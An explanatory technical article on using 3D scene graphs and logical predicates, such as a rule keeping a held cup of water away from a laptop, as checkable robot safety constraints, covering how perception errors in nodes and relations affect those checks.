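# 3D scene graphs and relational predicates as checkable robot safety constraints

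## What a checkable safety rule needs from a robot's perception

A 3D scene graph is a map of a scene whose nodes are objects with 3D positions and whose edges are relations between those objects. Robots can build such a map from their camera images. An engineer can then write a safety rule such as "keep liquids away from electronics" as a logical test on the map, and a program can check continually whether the rule holds. The approach combines scene graphs, which come from computer vision, with an older practice in planning and control of stating in logic or algebra what a machine must not do.

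Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of water across a table towards a laptop. Along the direction of travel, the cup's centre is at x = 0.25 m, its radius is 0.04 m, and the laptop's nearest edge is at x = 0.40 m. The gap between them is therefore 0.40 − 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.11 m. The cup isn't touching the laptop, and wouldn't touch it even if the arm lifted the cup over the keyboard. Most people would still want the arm to stop, but they wouldn't mind it carrying a dry sponge along the same path.

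Collision avoidance cannot distinguish between moving a cup of water and moving a sponge near a laptop, because it uses only the objects' shapes and positions. Widening the forbidden zone around the laptop doesn't help, since a zone wide enough for water also shuts out the sponge and the empty gripper. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, who drew this contrast in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), had a person steer a real arm through a scene with a laptop and books while a program corrected only for collisions and the arm's own limits. When the arm held a cup of water, it still broke at least one constraint in 41.90% of time steps, averaged over five runs. With an empty gripper in the same scene, there were no violations. Violations with the cup were to be expected because the program had no rule about water, but the result shows how many can remain when a robot relies on collision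 avoidance alone.

Robots that learn from demonstrations do not pick up the distinction on their own either. Many recent ones run a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps images and an instruction directly to actions. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movement but differ in meaning, such as handing a toy or a knife to a baby. They trained a VLA on safe tasks only and ran it on a real arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the matched unsafe ones. Adding demonstrations of refusal to the training cut the unsafe figure to 0.4%, so explicit rules are not the only remedy. In simulation, though, the failures that remained after this training were concentrated in pairs whose safe and unsafe versions look almost alike.

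### The scene as a graph

Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026), in *3D Scene Graphs*, a survey from June, give a definition broad enough to cover most versions of the idea. A 3D scene graph is a tuple

G = (V, V_g, V_f, E, E_f, [L])

and the cup and laptop fill it in as follows.

| Part | Meaning | In the cup scene |
|---|---|---|
| V | nodes | gripper, cup, laptop, table |
| V_g | the points of the 3D map that each node occupies | cup: points within 0.04 m of a vertical axis at x = 0.25 m; laptop: points from x = 0.40 m onwards |
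| V_f | node attributes | cup: "contains liquid"; laptop: "is electronic" |
| E | edges, each running from one node to another | gripper → cup; cup → laptop; laptop → table |
| E_f | edge attributes | "holds"; "next to", with a gap of 0.11 m; "sits on" |
| [L] | optional layers | left out here; in a map of a whole flat, objects would sit in a layer below rooms |

The definition allows several edges between the same two nodes, so a cup can be both "next to" a laptop and "smaller than" it. Any part of the tuple may also have a time index. If the cup is in a moving gripper, its position and its distance from the laptop need time indices. Its contents need one too, because someone may drink the water.

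Some entries in the table are harder to obtain than others. Software usually builds the nodes by cutting objects out of each image and merging the pieces in 3D using depth measurements, which also give the objects' positions and sizes. Those measurements don't establish "contains liquid", and a camera that views an opaque mug from the side records the same picture whether the mug is full or empty. *3D Scene Graph* (Armeni, He and colleagues, 2019) lists class, material, size, texture, volume and several other properties for an object node to store, but not the object's contents. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety logic needs definite statements about hidden states such as isHot or isConductive, which the standard scene-graph datasets often lack. Brunke and colleagues avoid the problem by passing the held object to a language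 model under the name "cup of water", so the label already states that the cup contains water.

### Predicates, grounding and rules

A predicate is a test on one or more objects that comes out true or false. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) defines a predicate by a name, an ordered list of arguments and a classifier, which is a function that takes the current state of the world and the chosen objects and returns true or false. Near(a, b) has a truth value only when specific objects replace a and b, as in Near(cup, laptop).

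Grounding ties a symbol in a rule to a particular object or measurement in the scene. In *ViPlan* (2025), a benchmark for planning from images, for example, (holding ?m) becomes (holding bowl). Roboticists also use the word for the V_g of the tuple, which ties a node to a region of space. A checkable rule depends on both links, because the word "electronics" must be linked to the laptop's node and that node must be linked to a place on the table.

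Athalye and colleagues distinguish two ways of computing a predicate. The first uses measured features. Near(cup, laptop) can be computed this way, by checking whether the distance between the two objects is below a threshold. The second uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. The prompt contains the predicate with its objects filled in, and the model has to answer "true", "false" or "unknown". ContainsLiquid(cup) would most likely be computed this way.

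A rule is a logical formula built from predicates that must hold while the robot acts. For the cup and the laptop it could read:

for all objects a and b: Held(a) and ContainsLiquid(a) and Electronic(b) → not Near(a, b)

Let Near be true when the gap is smaller than a distance d, which the rule's author must choose. With d = 0.10 m, the rule holds in the example by one centimetre, a signed number called the rule's margin. With d = 0.15 m, the arm has already broken the rule. In training, a broken rule can produce a cost, which is a penalty signal to the learning policy. For the sponge, ContainsLiquid is false, so the condition on the left of the arrow fails and the rule holds at any distance.

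That last step makes the rule useful, but it is also where poor perception causes problems. The formula is true for a dry sponge, but also for a full cup whose water the system has failed to detect. It is also true if the laptop is missing from the graph, because then there is no object b to test. The truth value alone therefore cannot distinguish a safe scene from an incomplete graph. Position errors matter too. At d = 0.10 m, an error of two centimetres in the laptop's edge can reverse the result.

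The safety check therefore depends heavily on how a system treats what it has not established. Athalye and colleagues count "unknown" as "false". That may do little harm in the tasks they want to plan, such as wiping a table, but in the rule above it would allow every cup whose contents the model could not make out. Wu and colleagues reject this convention, which logicians call the closed-world assumption, because a robot's view of its surroundings is always partial. Their checker has a third outcome, UNKNOWN. When it occurs, the system asks the user a question and adds the answer to its records before checking the plan again. The drawback is that the robot interrupts people. Asking also does nothing for a laptop that perception has missed entirely, since a system can only ask about objects it has some reason to suspect.

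### Judging the scene without predicates

A VLM can also judge safety without a graph, as an end-to-end judge, which is a model that looks at images or a plan and returns a safety verdict or score with no explicit predicates in between. One prompt in *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of how well VLMs detect unsafe actions by household robots, assigns the model the role of a robot safety expert, supplies video frames, and limits the verdict to "Safe" or "Dangerous". For the cup and laptop, the right answer is presumably "Dangerous", but that verdict doesn't include a gap of 0.11 m or an attribute "contains liquid" that someone could compare with the actual table.

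Chen and colleagues also tried a judge as a safety layer around a VLA. The judge received the instruction and the camera image at the start of a task and again about every twenty steps, and it could either let the action through or make the arm hold still. It caught all the electrical hazards, the category closest to water over a laptop, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compared three VLMs on three robot case studies and found that they can give useful warnings before an unsafe event. That evaluation ran offline, and the paper leaves continuous monitoring of a working robot to future work.

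The two designs overlap more than their definitions suggest. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, found free-form VLM judgments too noisy to train on, so they split the judgment into separate questions. For two of their navigation tasks, a VLM scores each frame from 0 to 1 on five points, including how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is touching it, and a weighted sum of the scores gives the severity. The questions have names, as predicates do, but each score is an impression of the whole image and isn't tied to a particular node or measured distance. Conversely, when a VLM evaluates a predicate such as ContainsLiquid(cup), the answer is also a model's judgment. In the graph-based design, though, the question is narrow, the answer belongs to one object, and a written formula combines the answers. A VLM judge doesn't need anyone to think of the predicate beforehand,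 so it could flag a lit candle under a balloon, which a rule about liquids and electronics doesn't cover.

### Where a rule enters, and how recent the idea is

A rule in this form can be applied before the robot moves, while it moves, or during training. Before the robot moves, a checker can test a plan step by step. Wu and colleagues do this with plans from a language model, and Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, do it with the routes that a command such as "go to the hall" leaves unstated, though they stress that their certificates hold only relative to the graph. While the arm moves, a safety filter can change the commanded motion as little as possible to keep it within the rules. The filter of Brunke and colleagues runs 45 times a second and, in the laptop scene, cut violations with the cup of water to zero, as counted against the constraints and map that the system itself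 had produced. In training, violations become costs. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how SafeVLA links the design of safety predicates to costs, then uses constrained reinforcement learning to maximise reward while keeping expected total cost under a set limit. Each use needs something different from perception. A plan checker can wait for a better view or ask a person, a filter has to use whatever the map contains at that instant, and training needs a cost at every step. Tayal and Nambi point out that labels for these costs are generally unavailable when the robot works from images.

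In 2019, Armeni and colleagues extended the scene graph, until then a way of annotating flat images, to 3D. Their graph had layers for the building, its rooms, the objects and the cameras, and covered only static indoor scenes. *ConceptGraphs* (2023) made the graphs open-vocabulary, so they can include objects and concepts outside any list fixed at training time. Such graphs have been used for safety checks mostly since 2024. Examples include the filter by Brunke and colleagues, VeriGraph, which tests proposed manipulation steps against constraints on a graph, and RoboGuard, which ties contextual safety rules to a graph.

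Checking actions against a scene graph is not yet established practice in manipulation. Rotondi and colleagues find that the graph is used there mainly to locate the object the robot should pick up, and they list checking the preconditions and effects of actions against it among future directions. They think VLAs have the most to gain, because these models act only on the current image and an instruction. Their example is a metal bottle that someone filled with water earlier. It looks exactly like an empty one, so only a stored attribute, "full", would give the robot a reason to grip it harder and keep it upright.

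## Building object nodes and their properties from camera images

An attribute such as "full" needs an object node to hold it, and software has to build that node from separate camera images. In each image, a bottle is a patch of pixels with no link to its patch in the previous image. The software has to find the patches, work out which ones belong to the same object, and locate that object in the room. In 2023, *ConceptGraphs* described a way to do this with existing models, which avoided the need to collect 3D training data. Researchers were still using it as a baseline in autumn 2026.

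### From patches of pixels to nodes

The pipeline takes a sequence of frames, each with a colour image, a depth image that gives the distance from the camera to the surface seen at each pixel, and the camera's position and direction.

Segment Anything, a model that outlines whatever looks like a separate thing, draws masks on the colour image. It is class-agnostic, meaning that it masks the cup without labelling it "cup", so an object that nobody listed can still get a mask. A second model, CLIP, converts each masked patch into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for pictures of similar things. The system then uses the depth image and the camera position to convert the mask's pixels into 3D points, and a clustering step removes stray ones. The cup in one frame is now a small cloud of points with an embedding.

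The pipeline must now decide whether the cloud is a new object or another view of an old one. It compares the cloud with every object in the map that overlaps it at all, and adds two scores:

similarity = geometric similarity + semantic similarity

The geometric score is the fraction of points in the new cloud that lie within 2.5 cm of a point in the existing object. The semantic score is (c + 1)/2, where c is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Both scores range from 0 to 1. The cloud joins the object with the highest sum if that sum is above 1.1. Otherwise, it becomes a new node.

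Suppose the map already has a node for the cup, built from four earlier views, and a new frame yields a cloud of 200 points. If 150 of them lie within 2.5 cm of the node's points, the geometric score is 150/200 = 0.75. If the cosine similarity between the embeddings is 0.80, the semantic score is (1 + 0.80)/2 = 0.90, and the sum is 1.65. Because the cup stands on the table, the pipeline also compares the cloud with the table's node. If 40 points are close enough to that node and the cosine similarity is 0.40, the geometric score is 0.20, the semantic score is 0.70, and the sum is 0.90. The cup has the higher sum, so the pipeline adds the new points to the cup's cloud, thins the result, and averages the embeddings as (4 × old + new)/5.

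The semantic score can't exceed 1.0, so two views can't meet the threshold on appearance alone. Suppose the arm carries the cup from x = 0.10 m to x = 0.25 m between two clear views. The old cloud covers 0.06 to 0.14 m and the new one 0.21 to 0.29 m, so they don't overlap, and the pipeline creates a second cup while the first stays in the map. The design is meant for rooms where little moves. *ConceptGraphs* demonstrates, in simulation, a robot that deletes objects from its map when it no longer observes them, but mostly leaves changes over time to future work.

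Overlap alone can also cause two dissimilar objects to be merged. When a phone lies on a closed laptop, all of its points may be within 2.5 cm of the laptop, which gives a geometric score of 1.0. Even a cosine similarity of zero adds 0.5, and the total of 1.5 is well above the threshold. If the laptop is already in the map and the phone isn't, the phone becomes part of the laptop. *OVIP-SG* (2026), a system for mapping small objects, lists this merging among the errors it tries to correct.

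The pipeline names objects last, after the final frame. For each object, it picks up to ten views that contributed the most clean points and sends the image crops to LLaVA, a VLM, with the prompt "describe the central object in the image". LLaVA's captions were unreliable across viewpoints, so GPT-4 condenses them into one caption and a short tag, or marks the node "invalid" if they conflict. GPT-4 is instructed to treat an object that several captions mention as probably real. This is sensible for naming objects, but it could leave out an object's contents. If one view from above shows water and nine from the side show a white mug, the summary is likely to be "white mug".

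### How often the nodes are right

*ConceptGraphs* used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to check nodes in seven scenes from Replica, a dataset of detailed reconstructions of rooms and offices. A node counted as correct if at least two of three workers accepted its caption. On average, 71% of nodes were correct, ranging from 65% to 78%. The workers found between 23 and 60 valid objects and 0 to 5 duplicates per scene. A variant that started with an image tagger and an object detector instead of class-agnostic masks reached 61%.

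Most of the wrong labels came from LLaVA. Captioning models have improved much since 2023, so the same pipeline would probably do better today. The figure also measures only precision, so objects without nodes don't lower it. *ConceptGraphs* acknowledges that the graph sometimes lacks small or thin objects, but doesn't give a rate. A rule about cups could therefore miss a cup that has no node.

Kassab, Morin and colleagues (2025) built a more demanding test, *OpenLex3D*. They recruited their own annotators, citing an analysis in which Mechanical Turk workers labelled between 22.8% and 44.8% of images wrongly. Four people labelled each object in 23 indoor scenes, producing about eleven labels per object. The labels are grouped into synonyms, things depicted on the object (a tree printed on a cushion), things that look similar, and clutter, which means the labels of neighbouring objects. For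 each point of a map, the benchmark ranks a list of 1,000 to 3,000 words by how well they fit the map's embedding at that point, and examines the top five. The point counts as a synonym if any of those five words is a synonym. Points with no counterpart in the map count as missing.

The table gives the synonym scores, where 1.0 is perfect. Kassab and colleagues measured the two versions of the 2023 pipeline. The last row is from *TRACKGRAPH* (Hellesylt, Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues, 2026).

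| Method | Replica | ScanNet++ | HM3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pipeline, averaged image embeddings | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 2023 pipeline, short descriptions by GPT | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Masks tracked from image to image (2026) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Replica is the tidiest of the three datasets. ScanNet++ has real, cluttered rooms recorded with an iPhone, with noisy depth readings, and HM3D has scans of whole buildings. With image embeddings, the 2023 pipeline left 2% of the material missing on Replica and 13% on ScanNet++, and its clutter score on Replica was 24%. A clutter error could mean that the points of a cup beside a laptop are labelled "laptop". Kassab and colleagues attribute such errors partly to masks that merge small items on tables and partly to features that leak in from neighbouring objects in the same image.

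The 2026 system by Hellesylt and colleagues changes the matching step. It runs the segmentation model only on every 24th frame and uses a second vision model to carry the masks through the frames between, so most views of an object are already linked in the image before any comparison in 3D. It also keeps the embeddings from different tracks separate instead of averaging them as the older pipeline does, and this change alone raised the Replica score from 0.45 to 0.50. The whole system ran at 7.5 frames a second on a four-legged robot's onboard computer.

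Their comparison includes the 2023 pipeline only in its image-embedding version. The new system scores higher than the version with GPT descriptions on Replica, but clearly lower on the two harder datasets. In cluttered rooms, then, better object descriptions raised the score more than better tracking did. Tracking in the image still seems to help in general. *LEXI-SG* (2026), which also links masks this way, matched one of the strongest earlier systems on Replica and ScanNet++ and had the best synonym score in its comparison on HM3D.

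Progress on the original measures looks slower. *OpenSplatGraph* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a node precision of 0.73, against 0.71 for the 2023 pipeline, and a duplicate rate of 5.94%, against 6.77%. The system stores a dense map of embeddings and creates a node for an object only when someone enters a query that matches it. This would be a problem for a safety checker, because the graph has no laptop until someone enters a query such as "laptop" or "electronic device". A checker could work around this by running a fixed set of queries taken from its rules. The graph might still lack small objects, since the system discards any cluster of fewer than ten cells, each 5 cm wide, and a cup 8 cm wide and 10 cm tall can fit inside eight.

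An object with the correct name can also have the wrong outline, which matters because the distance in the cup rule depends on where the laptop's edge is. In a second task, Kassab and colleagues asked for objects by name and scored how well the returned points overlapped the real object. With image embeddings, the 2023 pipeline scored 22 out of 100 on Replica when the overlap had to reach a quarter, and 11 when it had to reach half. The 2026 tracking system scored 31 and 16. On the four-legged robot, Hellesylt and colleagues used map cells 12.5 cm wide. Cells of that size are fine for walking to the right object, but they are wider than the 11 cm gap between the cup and the laptop.

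### Properties that shape doesn't show

All these scores measure the accuracy of object names and outlines. OpenLex3D's labels leave out material, colour and what an object can be used for. Safety rules often depend on these properties, some of which are easier to infer from a correct name than others.

A laptop is always electronic, so its class label is enough to establish Electronic(laptop). Being made of metal is also permanent, though paint or a cloth cover can hide it. By contrast, "contains liquid", "powered on" and "hot" can change while the object's shape and label stay the same. A camera may record some evidence of these states, such as a water surface seen from above, a lit screen or steam. But a pan that left the stove two minutes ago looks much like a cold one, and a laptop with a dark screen may be asleep with its battery connected.

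A system can infer some properties that aren't visible from an object's name. *ConceptGraphs* tested this with a wheeled robot surrounded by objects, using a language model to read the captions and decide which objects the robot could safely push. The robot went through a curtain and pushed a basketball aside, and it avoided bricks, an iron dumbbell and a flower pot. This works for a basketball because basketballs are nearly always light, but it can't determine whether a mug is full, since mugs are often full and often empty.

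Another way to find an object's properties is to ask a VLM more questions about it. *VIZOR* (Madhavaram, Sengar and colleagues, 2026) renders every object from several sides, sends the views to a multimodal model, and merges the answers into one record of colour, geometry, function and structure. These properties mostly describe what kind of thing the object is. They also come from a finished 3D scan, so a cup's record doesn't change if someone fills it afterwards.

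Wu and colleagues designed the perception in their system, VIRF, specifically for safety rules. VIRF calls a VLM in three rounds. The first is meant to miss as few objects as possible, and the later ones add detail.

In the first round, the model receives the whole image and a list of object categories, and returns a bounding box and a category for each object it finds. The prompt requires a confidence of 1.0 for every detection, so later stages can't use confidence to separate a doubtful laptop from an obvious one.

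In the second round, the model receives the image cropped to each object's box, along with the object's label from the first round. It must fill in two fields, "state" and "material", using the vocabulary of the safety rules. The prompt's example is a kitchen knife with the material "metal" and an empty list of states. The material may also be "unknown", but the example has no such entry for states, so an empty list could mean either that the knife is in no notable state or that the image didn't show one. This ambiguity matters for an object such as a cup, though VIRF's logic limits the damage by treating an unstated fact as unknown.

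The third round gives the model the object labels and the full image and asks how the objects are placed relative to one another.

Some properties then follow by definition. Wu and colleagues attach "conductive" to the material metal, and every metal object inherits it. A rule about conductive objects can therefore cover a screwdriver even if the rule's writer never mentioned screwdrivers, as long as the second round identifies the material correctly.

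An evaluation on 30 simulated household scenes compared the pipeline with a version that replaced the first round with an open-vocabulary object detector but kept the later questions.

| | VLM in all three rounds | Detector first, then VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 76.3% | 35.8% |
| Object instances per scene | 174 | 109 |
| Object classes per scene | 55 | 36 |
| Time per scene | 168 s | 85 s |

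Since only the first round differed, the 40-percentage-point gap comes from how the system finds objects. A poor box or wrong label at the start introduces errors into later questions, because the second prompt already contains the label. Rotondi and colleagues describe the same problem for scene graphs in general, where early errors in a chain of perception modules lead to duplicated, fragmented or missing nodes.

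The 76.3% accuracy is for the whole graph, so it doesn't show how often a state such as "contains liquid" was right. Roughly a quarter of the graph's content was wrong, and this was in simulated images. For their main safety tests, Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by merging graphs from three to five views of each scene and having a person correct the remaining errors. Those results therefore measure the plan checker with near-perfect perception.

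Perception also takes nearly three minutes, while an arm moving at 10 cm a second reaches the laptop in about one second. Faster models would shorten the perception time, and a checker could query two objects instead of 174. But a robot is still unlikely to work out the contents of every container afresh while it moves, so it has to look them up.

### Keeping a record of past events

In the metal bottle example from Rotondi and colleagues, a camera could only have shown that the bottle was being filled while somebody was filling it. If the robot filled the bottle or could see the tap, its software can write "full" to the node then and read it later.

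Keeping that entry correct is harder than writing it. Suppose the software marks the cup as containing liquid, and five minutes later the VLM detects no liquid in a new side view. If the newest result always replaces the older one, the robot loses its only evidence that the cup contains liquid. A more reliable system would let a view change the entry only if the view could have shown the contents, for example from above the rim. It could also use the weight measured in the gripper, since a cup of water weighs noticeably more than an empty one.

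The opposite error occurs when someone drinks the water while the camera points elsewhere. The entry "full" is then wrong, and the arm takes an unnecessary detour. This error is usually less harmful, so it seems reasonable for a safety checker to keep "contains liquid" until new evidence contradicts it.

Rotondi and colleagues describe several ways to record how a scene changes over time. Software can save a complete graph for each moment, which is simple but copies the table and the walls every time. It can create a new node for every observation, which preserves the history but doesn't identify which nodes represent the same cup. Most systems keep one node per object and let its attributes vary with time. This is compact, but the system must recognise the object when it sees it again, because writing an attribute to the wrong node leaves that attribute wrong for both objects.

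So the memory is reliable only if the system matches new detections to the right nodes. When the 2023 pipeline creates a second node for the cup at x = 0.25 m, the entry "contains liquid" stays on the node at x = 0.10 m. Nguyen and colleagues instead give a new detection the identity of the nearest earlier object with the same label within 35 cm. The cup would then keep its identity after a 15 cm move, unless its label changed from "cup" to "mug". But if someone replaced the full cup with an empty one in the same place, the empty cup would inherit the record.

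An object's appearance and history could help here, as a half-metre jump is more believable for a cup than for a sofa. But according to Rotondi and colleagues, current methods treat consistency almost entirely as geometry. They rarely check whether an object's attributes agree from one observation to the next, or model how uncertain those attributes are. The survey also notes that extracting every attribute in real time is often impractical, and suggests storing a compact representation from which software can retrieve details on demand. Choosing which attributes to extract is easier for checking safety rules than for a general-purpose robot, since the rules already name the attributes they need. However, software can't retrieve a past event, such as a container being filled, if no camera recorded it.

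### What faulty nodes do to the cup rule

The cup rule again uses d = 0.10 m, and the cup is 0.11 m from the laptop. A fault in a node can make the checker fail to report a real violation (a miss) or report one that didn't happen (a false alarm).

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The laptop has no node, or its points belong to the table's node | Miss: there is no electronic object to test |
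| Split | The laptop's screen and base are separate nodes, and only the screen counts as electronic | Miss: the checker measures to the wrong part |
| Duplicated | The cup has two nodes, one held and the other full | Miss: neither node meets both conditions |
| Mislabelled | A closed laptop gets the label "folder", or a dark placemat gets the label "laptop" | Miss for the folder, false alarm for the placemat |
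| Out of date | Someone has pushed the laptop 5 cm towards the cup, or has taken it away | Miss if it is closer, false alarm if it is gone |

Splitting an object into two nodes can allow motion that a safety rule was meant to prevent. Suppose a laptop is open, with its base covering x = 0.40 to 0.62 m and its screen at the far edge. If the base is labeled "black tray", the nearest electronic object begins at 0.62 m. The arm can then advance until the rim of the cup is at 0.52 m, which is 12 cm over the keyboard, and still satisfy the rule because the gap to the screen is exactly 0.10 m.

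A duplicate is often harmless. Two identical nodes for the laptop produce the same result twice, which only matters if something counts the violations. The duplicated cup is worse because the formula requires a single object to be both held and full. In the example with the moved cup, only the new node is marked as held and only the old one as full, so the checker reports no violation however close the cup is to the laptop. An outdated duplicate of the laptop can instead cause a false violation that keeps the arm away from an empty patch of table.

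Whether an out-of-date position changes the result of a check depends on the size of the error. If someone has pushed the laptop 5 cm closer since its position was last updated, the checker still computes a gap of 0.11 m when the real gap is 0.06 m. Out-of-date attributes also cause errors. The checker misses a violation if somebody has filled a cup unobserved, and raises a false alarm if somebody has emptied one.

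Every fault in the table can cause the checker to miss a hazard, but fewer can cause false alarms, because the rule counts as satisfied whenever the graph lacks one of its conditions. Wu and colleagues chose their slower perception pipeline for this reason, arguing that a falsely reported hazard can be corrected later, while an overlooked bottle of chemicals may not be. They also gave their checker deliberately faulty graphs, with an object listed as both plastic and metal or with an unknown liquid, and the system stopped to ask a question in every case.

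Those faults are visible in the graph, but a laptop mislabeled as a folder creates no contradiction there, and neither does a split base with a plausible label. For the cup, the robot can also use its gripper sensors. If they register that the fingers have closed on something, and the graph has no held object or has one whose contents haven't been established, the software has a reason to stop before the arm moves. The sensors can't provide this check for the laptop because the robot never touches it.

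## Finding the relations between objects

A graph can have correct nodes for the cup and the laptop but no edge between them. If the checker reads relations from the graph's edges, the missing edge matters for the cup rule, which compares two objects. Software can add the edge by computing the relation from the positions and sizes stored on the nodes, or by using a model to label it.

### Measuring a relation or asking for it

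Madhavaram and colleagues compute edges for every pair of objects. Their rules convert the angle between two objects' centres into a direction such as "right and above", and each edge also stores the angle and a distance. The same bounding boxes always give the same directions and distances, and anyone can check them with a tape measure. But geometry doesn't determine every relation. For example, a laptop next to a socket may have the same position and size whether or not it is plugged in.

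A vision-language model (VLM) can name relations that nobody wrote a rule for. *Relational Scene Graphs for Object Grounding of Natural Language Commands* (Kuhn, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) selects the image in which two objects together cover the most pixels, outlines both in colour, and asks a VLM for a short description of how they are placed. For one pair, the answer was "both are positioned around the same table, facing each other". This is more detailed than "next to", but it doesn't include a distance.

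Kuhn and colleagues tested whether such edges help a language model find an object that a person describes, such as "the cabinet below the office desk". Explicit relations helped, but a comparison of the two kinds of edge, which covered only five scenes, found no evidence that either was better. Finding an object requires only the relation that the speaker mentions, so the experiment left out "closest" and "farthest", which one of its datasets defines for every pair and which were often irrelevant. A safety check, however, needs the distance between two objects that nobody has mentioned.

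A program calculates distances between objects much more accurately than a model does if the objects' bounding boxes are right. *GraFT* (Du, Ropero and colleagues, 2026) used questions about how far apart objects in scanned rooms were, and scored the answers out of 100 by their closeness to the true value. The model in this table is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open VLM.

| Source of the distance | Score |
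|---|---|
| The model watches a video of the room | 15.5 |
| The model reads the true boxes as text and does the arithmetic | 29.7 |
| A program computes it from the true boxes | 96.5 |
| A program computes it from boxes that software detected | 41.5 |

A stronger model, GPT-o3, scored 40.6 from video alone, almost as much as the program using detected boxes. Computing a distance therefore removes the model's arithmetic errors but keeps all the errors in the boxes. Those errors become easier to trace, since a wrong distance must come from a wrong box.

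Some systems combine the two methods. In *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a VLM first names the relations in an image. A second program estimates each object's position and orientation, and the system computes the distance between the facing sides of each related pair. For the cup and laptop, this would give the 0.11 m distance needed to check the rule, but only if the VLM had listed a relation between them.

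### What a spanning tree leaves out

*ConceptGraphs* also filters the pairs before naming any relation. For every pair of objects, it computes the intersection over union of their 3D bounding boxes, which is the volume the boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. The box of a cup on a table usually overlaps the table's box slightly, because measured boxes are imprecise. But the score is zero both for a cup 11 cm from a laptop and for a cup across the room from it, so it can't distinguish a dangerous gap from a safe one.

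The pipeline then prunes the pairs to a minimum spanning tree, a set of links that connects the nodes without forming a loop. For n objects, the tree keeps n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a fraction of 2/n. That is 19 of 190 pairs (10%) for 20 objects and 99 of 4,950 (2%) for 100. The overlap scores would not favour keeping the cup and the laptop over any other pair of separated objects.

A tree can even leave out the link between two objects that touch. Suppose a wet cloth lies on the table with one corner against the laptop. The cloth, the laptop and the table all overlap one another, so their links form a loop. A tree cannot contain a loop, so it must leave out one link, possibly the one between the cloth and the laptop.

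For each remaining pair, GPT-4 receives the two objects' captions and 3D locations, but no image, and describes the likely relation, such as "a on b", with its reasoning. It can also produce relations such as "a backpack may be stored in a closet", which describe what people usually do with the objects. This could help a robot find a backpack, but a safety check requires knowing whether the backpack is in the closet now.

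The human raters who checked the nodes also checked these edges and accepted 88% of them on average, ranging from 79% to 100% across the seven scenes. For the variant that starts with an object detector, the average was 91%. Like the node figures, these measure only precision, so they don't count relations that the method missed. If a scene has 19 edges and 17 are right, precision is 0.89 even if one of the 171 discarded pairs was a cup of water next to a laptop.

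Newer systems still use this kind of filter. *Beyond Isolated Objects* (July 2026) creates candidate edges only where two boxes touch or overlap. A VLM then looks at each candidate pair, and the system removes the edge if the VLM answers "none". This should raise precision, but it can't restore a pair that never became a candidate. According to Rotondi and colleagues, many methods choose candidate pairs by geometric rules of thumb and so miss relations over longer distances, especially when they consider only objects that appear in the same image.

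### How well models name relations

Asking a model about every pair of objects would avoid the filter, but its answers may be wrong. *EmbodimentSemantic* (Jaber, S N et al., 2026) measured how often such answers are wrong, using correct relations from a simulator.

The test uses 500 recorded demonstrations in which a simulated arm moves a black bowl onto a plate. The demonstrations contain 62,250 moments, each with one image from a fixed camera and one from a camera on the robot's wrist. The seven objects are two black bowls, a plate, a ramekin, a cookie box, a cabinet and a stove. The eight relations form four opposite pairs: left of/right of, in front of/behind, on top of/below, and inside/contains.

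A program assigns one relation to each ordered pair of objects. If their boxes in the camera image overlap by more than 80% of the smaller box and at least one object is a bowl, the higher object is "on top of" the lower one, except that a special rule for the drawer task gives "inside" and "contains". For all other pairs, the program compares the distances between the objects along the simulator's two horizontal axes, and the larger distance determines whether the relation is front/behind or left/right. Seven objects form 42 ordered pairs, so each image from the fixed camera has 42 correct triplets, such as (bowl, left of, plate). The wrist camera captures fewer objects, and its images average about 17 triplets.

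Each model receives an image, the task description, the object names and the list of relations, and writes one triplet per line. A triplet counts as correct only if both objects, their order and the relation are correct, although a model may swap the names of the two identical bowls if it does so throughout an image. The main score is F1, which combines the share of a model's triplets that are correct with the share of the correct triplets that it found. The table also gives coverage, the share of the correct triplets whose relation word appears anywhere in the model's answer for the same image.

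| Model | Coverage, fixed camera | F1, fixed camera | F1, wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1-pro | 0.968 | 0.567 | 0.377 |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.969 | 0.221 | 0.147 |
| MomaGraph-R1 | 0.947 | 0.102 | 0.093 |

Gemini had the highest F1 of the ten models with both cameras. The best open model with the fixed camera, InternVL3-78B, reached 0.352. If a model lists 42 triplets for an image, an F1 of 0.567 means about 24 are correct. Gemini's coverage was 97%, but coverage is a very lenient measure, because a model that writes "left of" once gets credit for every "left of" in the image, whichever objects it names.

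Randomly picking one of the four horizontal directions for each of the 42 pairs would score up to about 0.25, and six of the ten models scored less than that. Some may have scored low because they listed too few triplets. The definitions of the directions may also explain part of the result. "Left" and "front" follow the simulator's axes, not the camera's view, so an answer that matches the picture can still count as wrong.

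Height doesn't depend on that convention, yet vertical relations had lower scores. Averaged over the models, F1 was 0.278 for "left of", 0.233 for "in front of", 0.196 for "on top of", 0.191 for "inside" and 0.153 for "contains". This is a concern for safety rules, because a cup on top of a laptop is usually a greater hazard than one to its left. But the labels for these relations are also less certain, because a bowl that only stands in front of the cabinet could overlap it in the image and get a vertical label.

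The images are only 128 by 128 pixels, which probably makes the task harder than with a normal robot camera. In other ways the test is easy, since the models don't have to find or name the objects themselves. The test has no "near" relation, so a cup in front of a laptop has the same label at 11 cm as at 1 cm. Even a perfect score therefore wouldn't show that a model can apply the cup rule.

These results are for the Gemini 3 generation and open models from the same period. No later model appears to have a published score on this benchmark. Newer models may well do better, but how much better is unknown.

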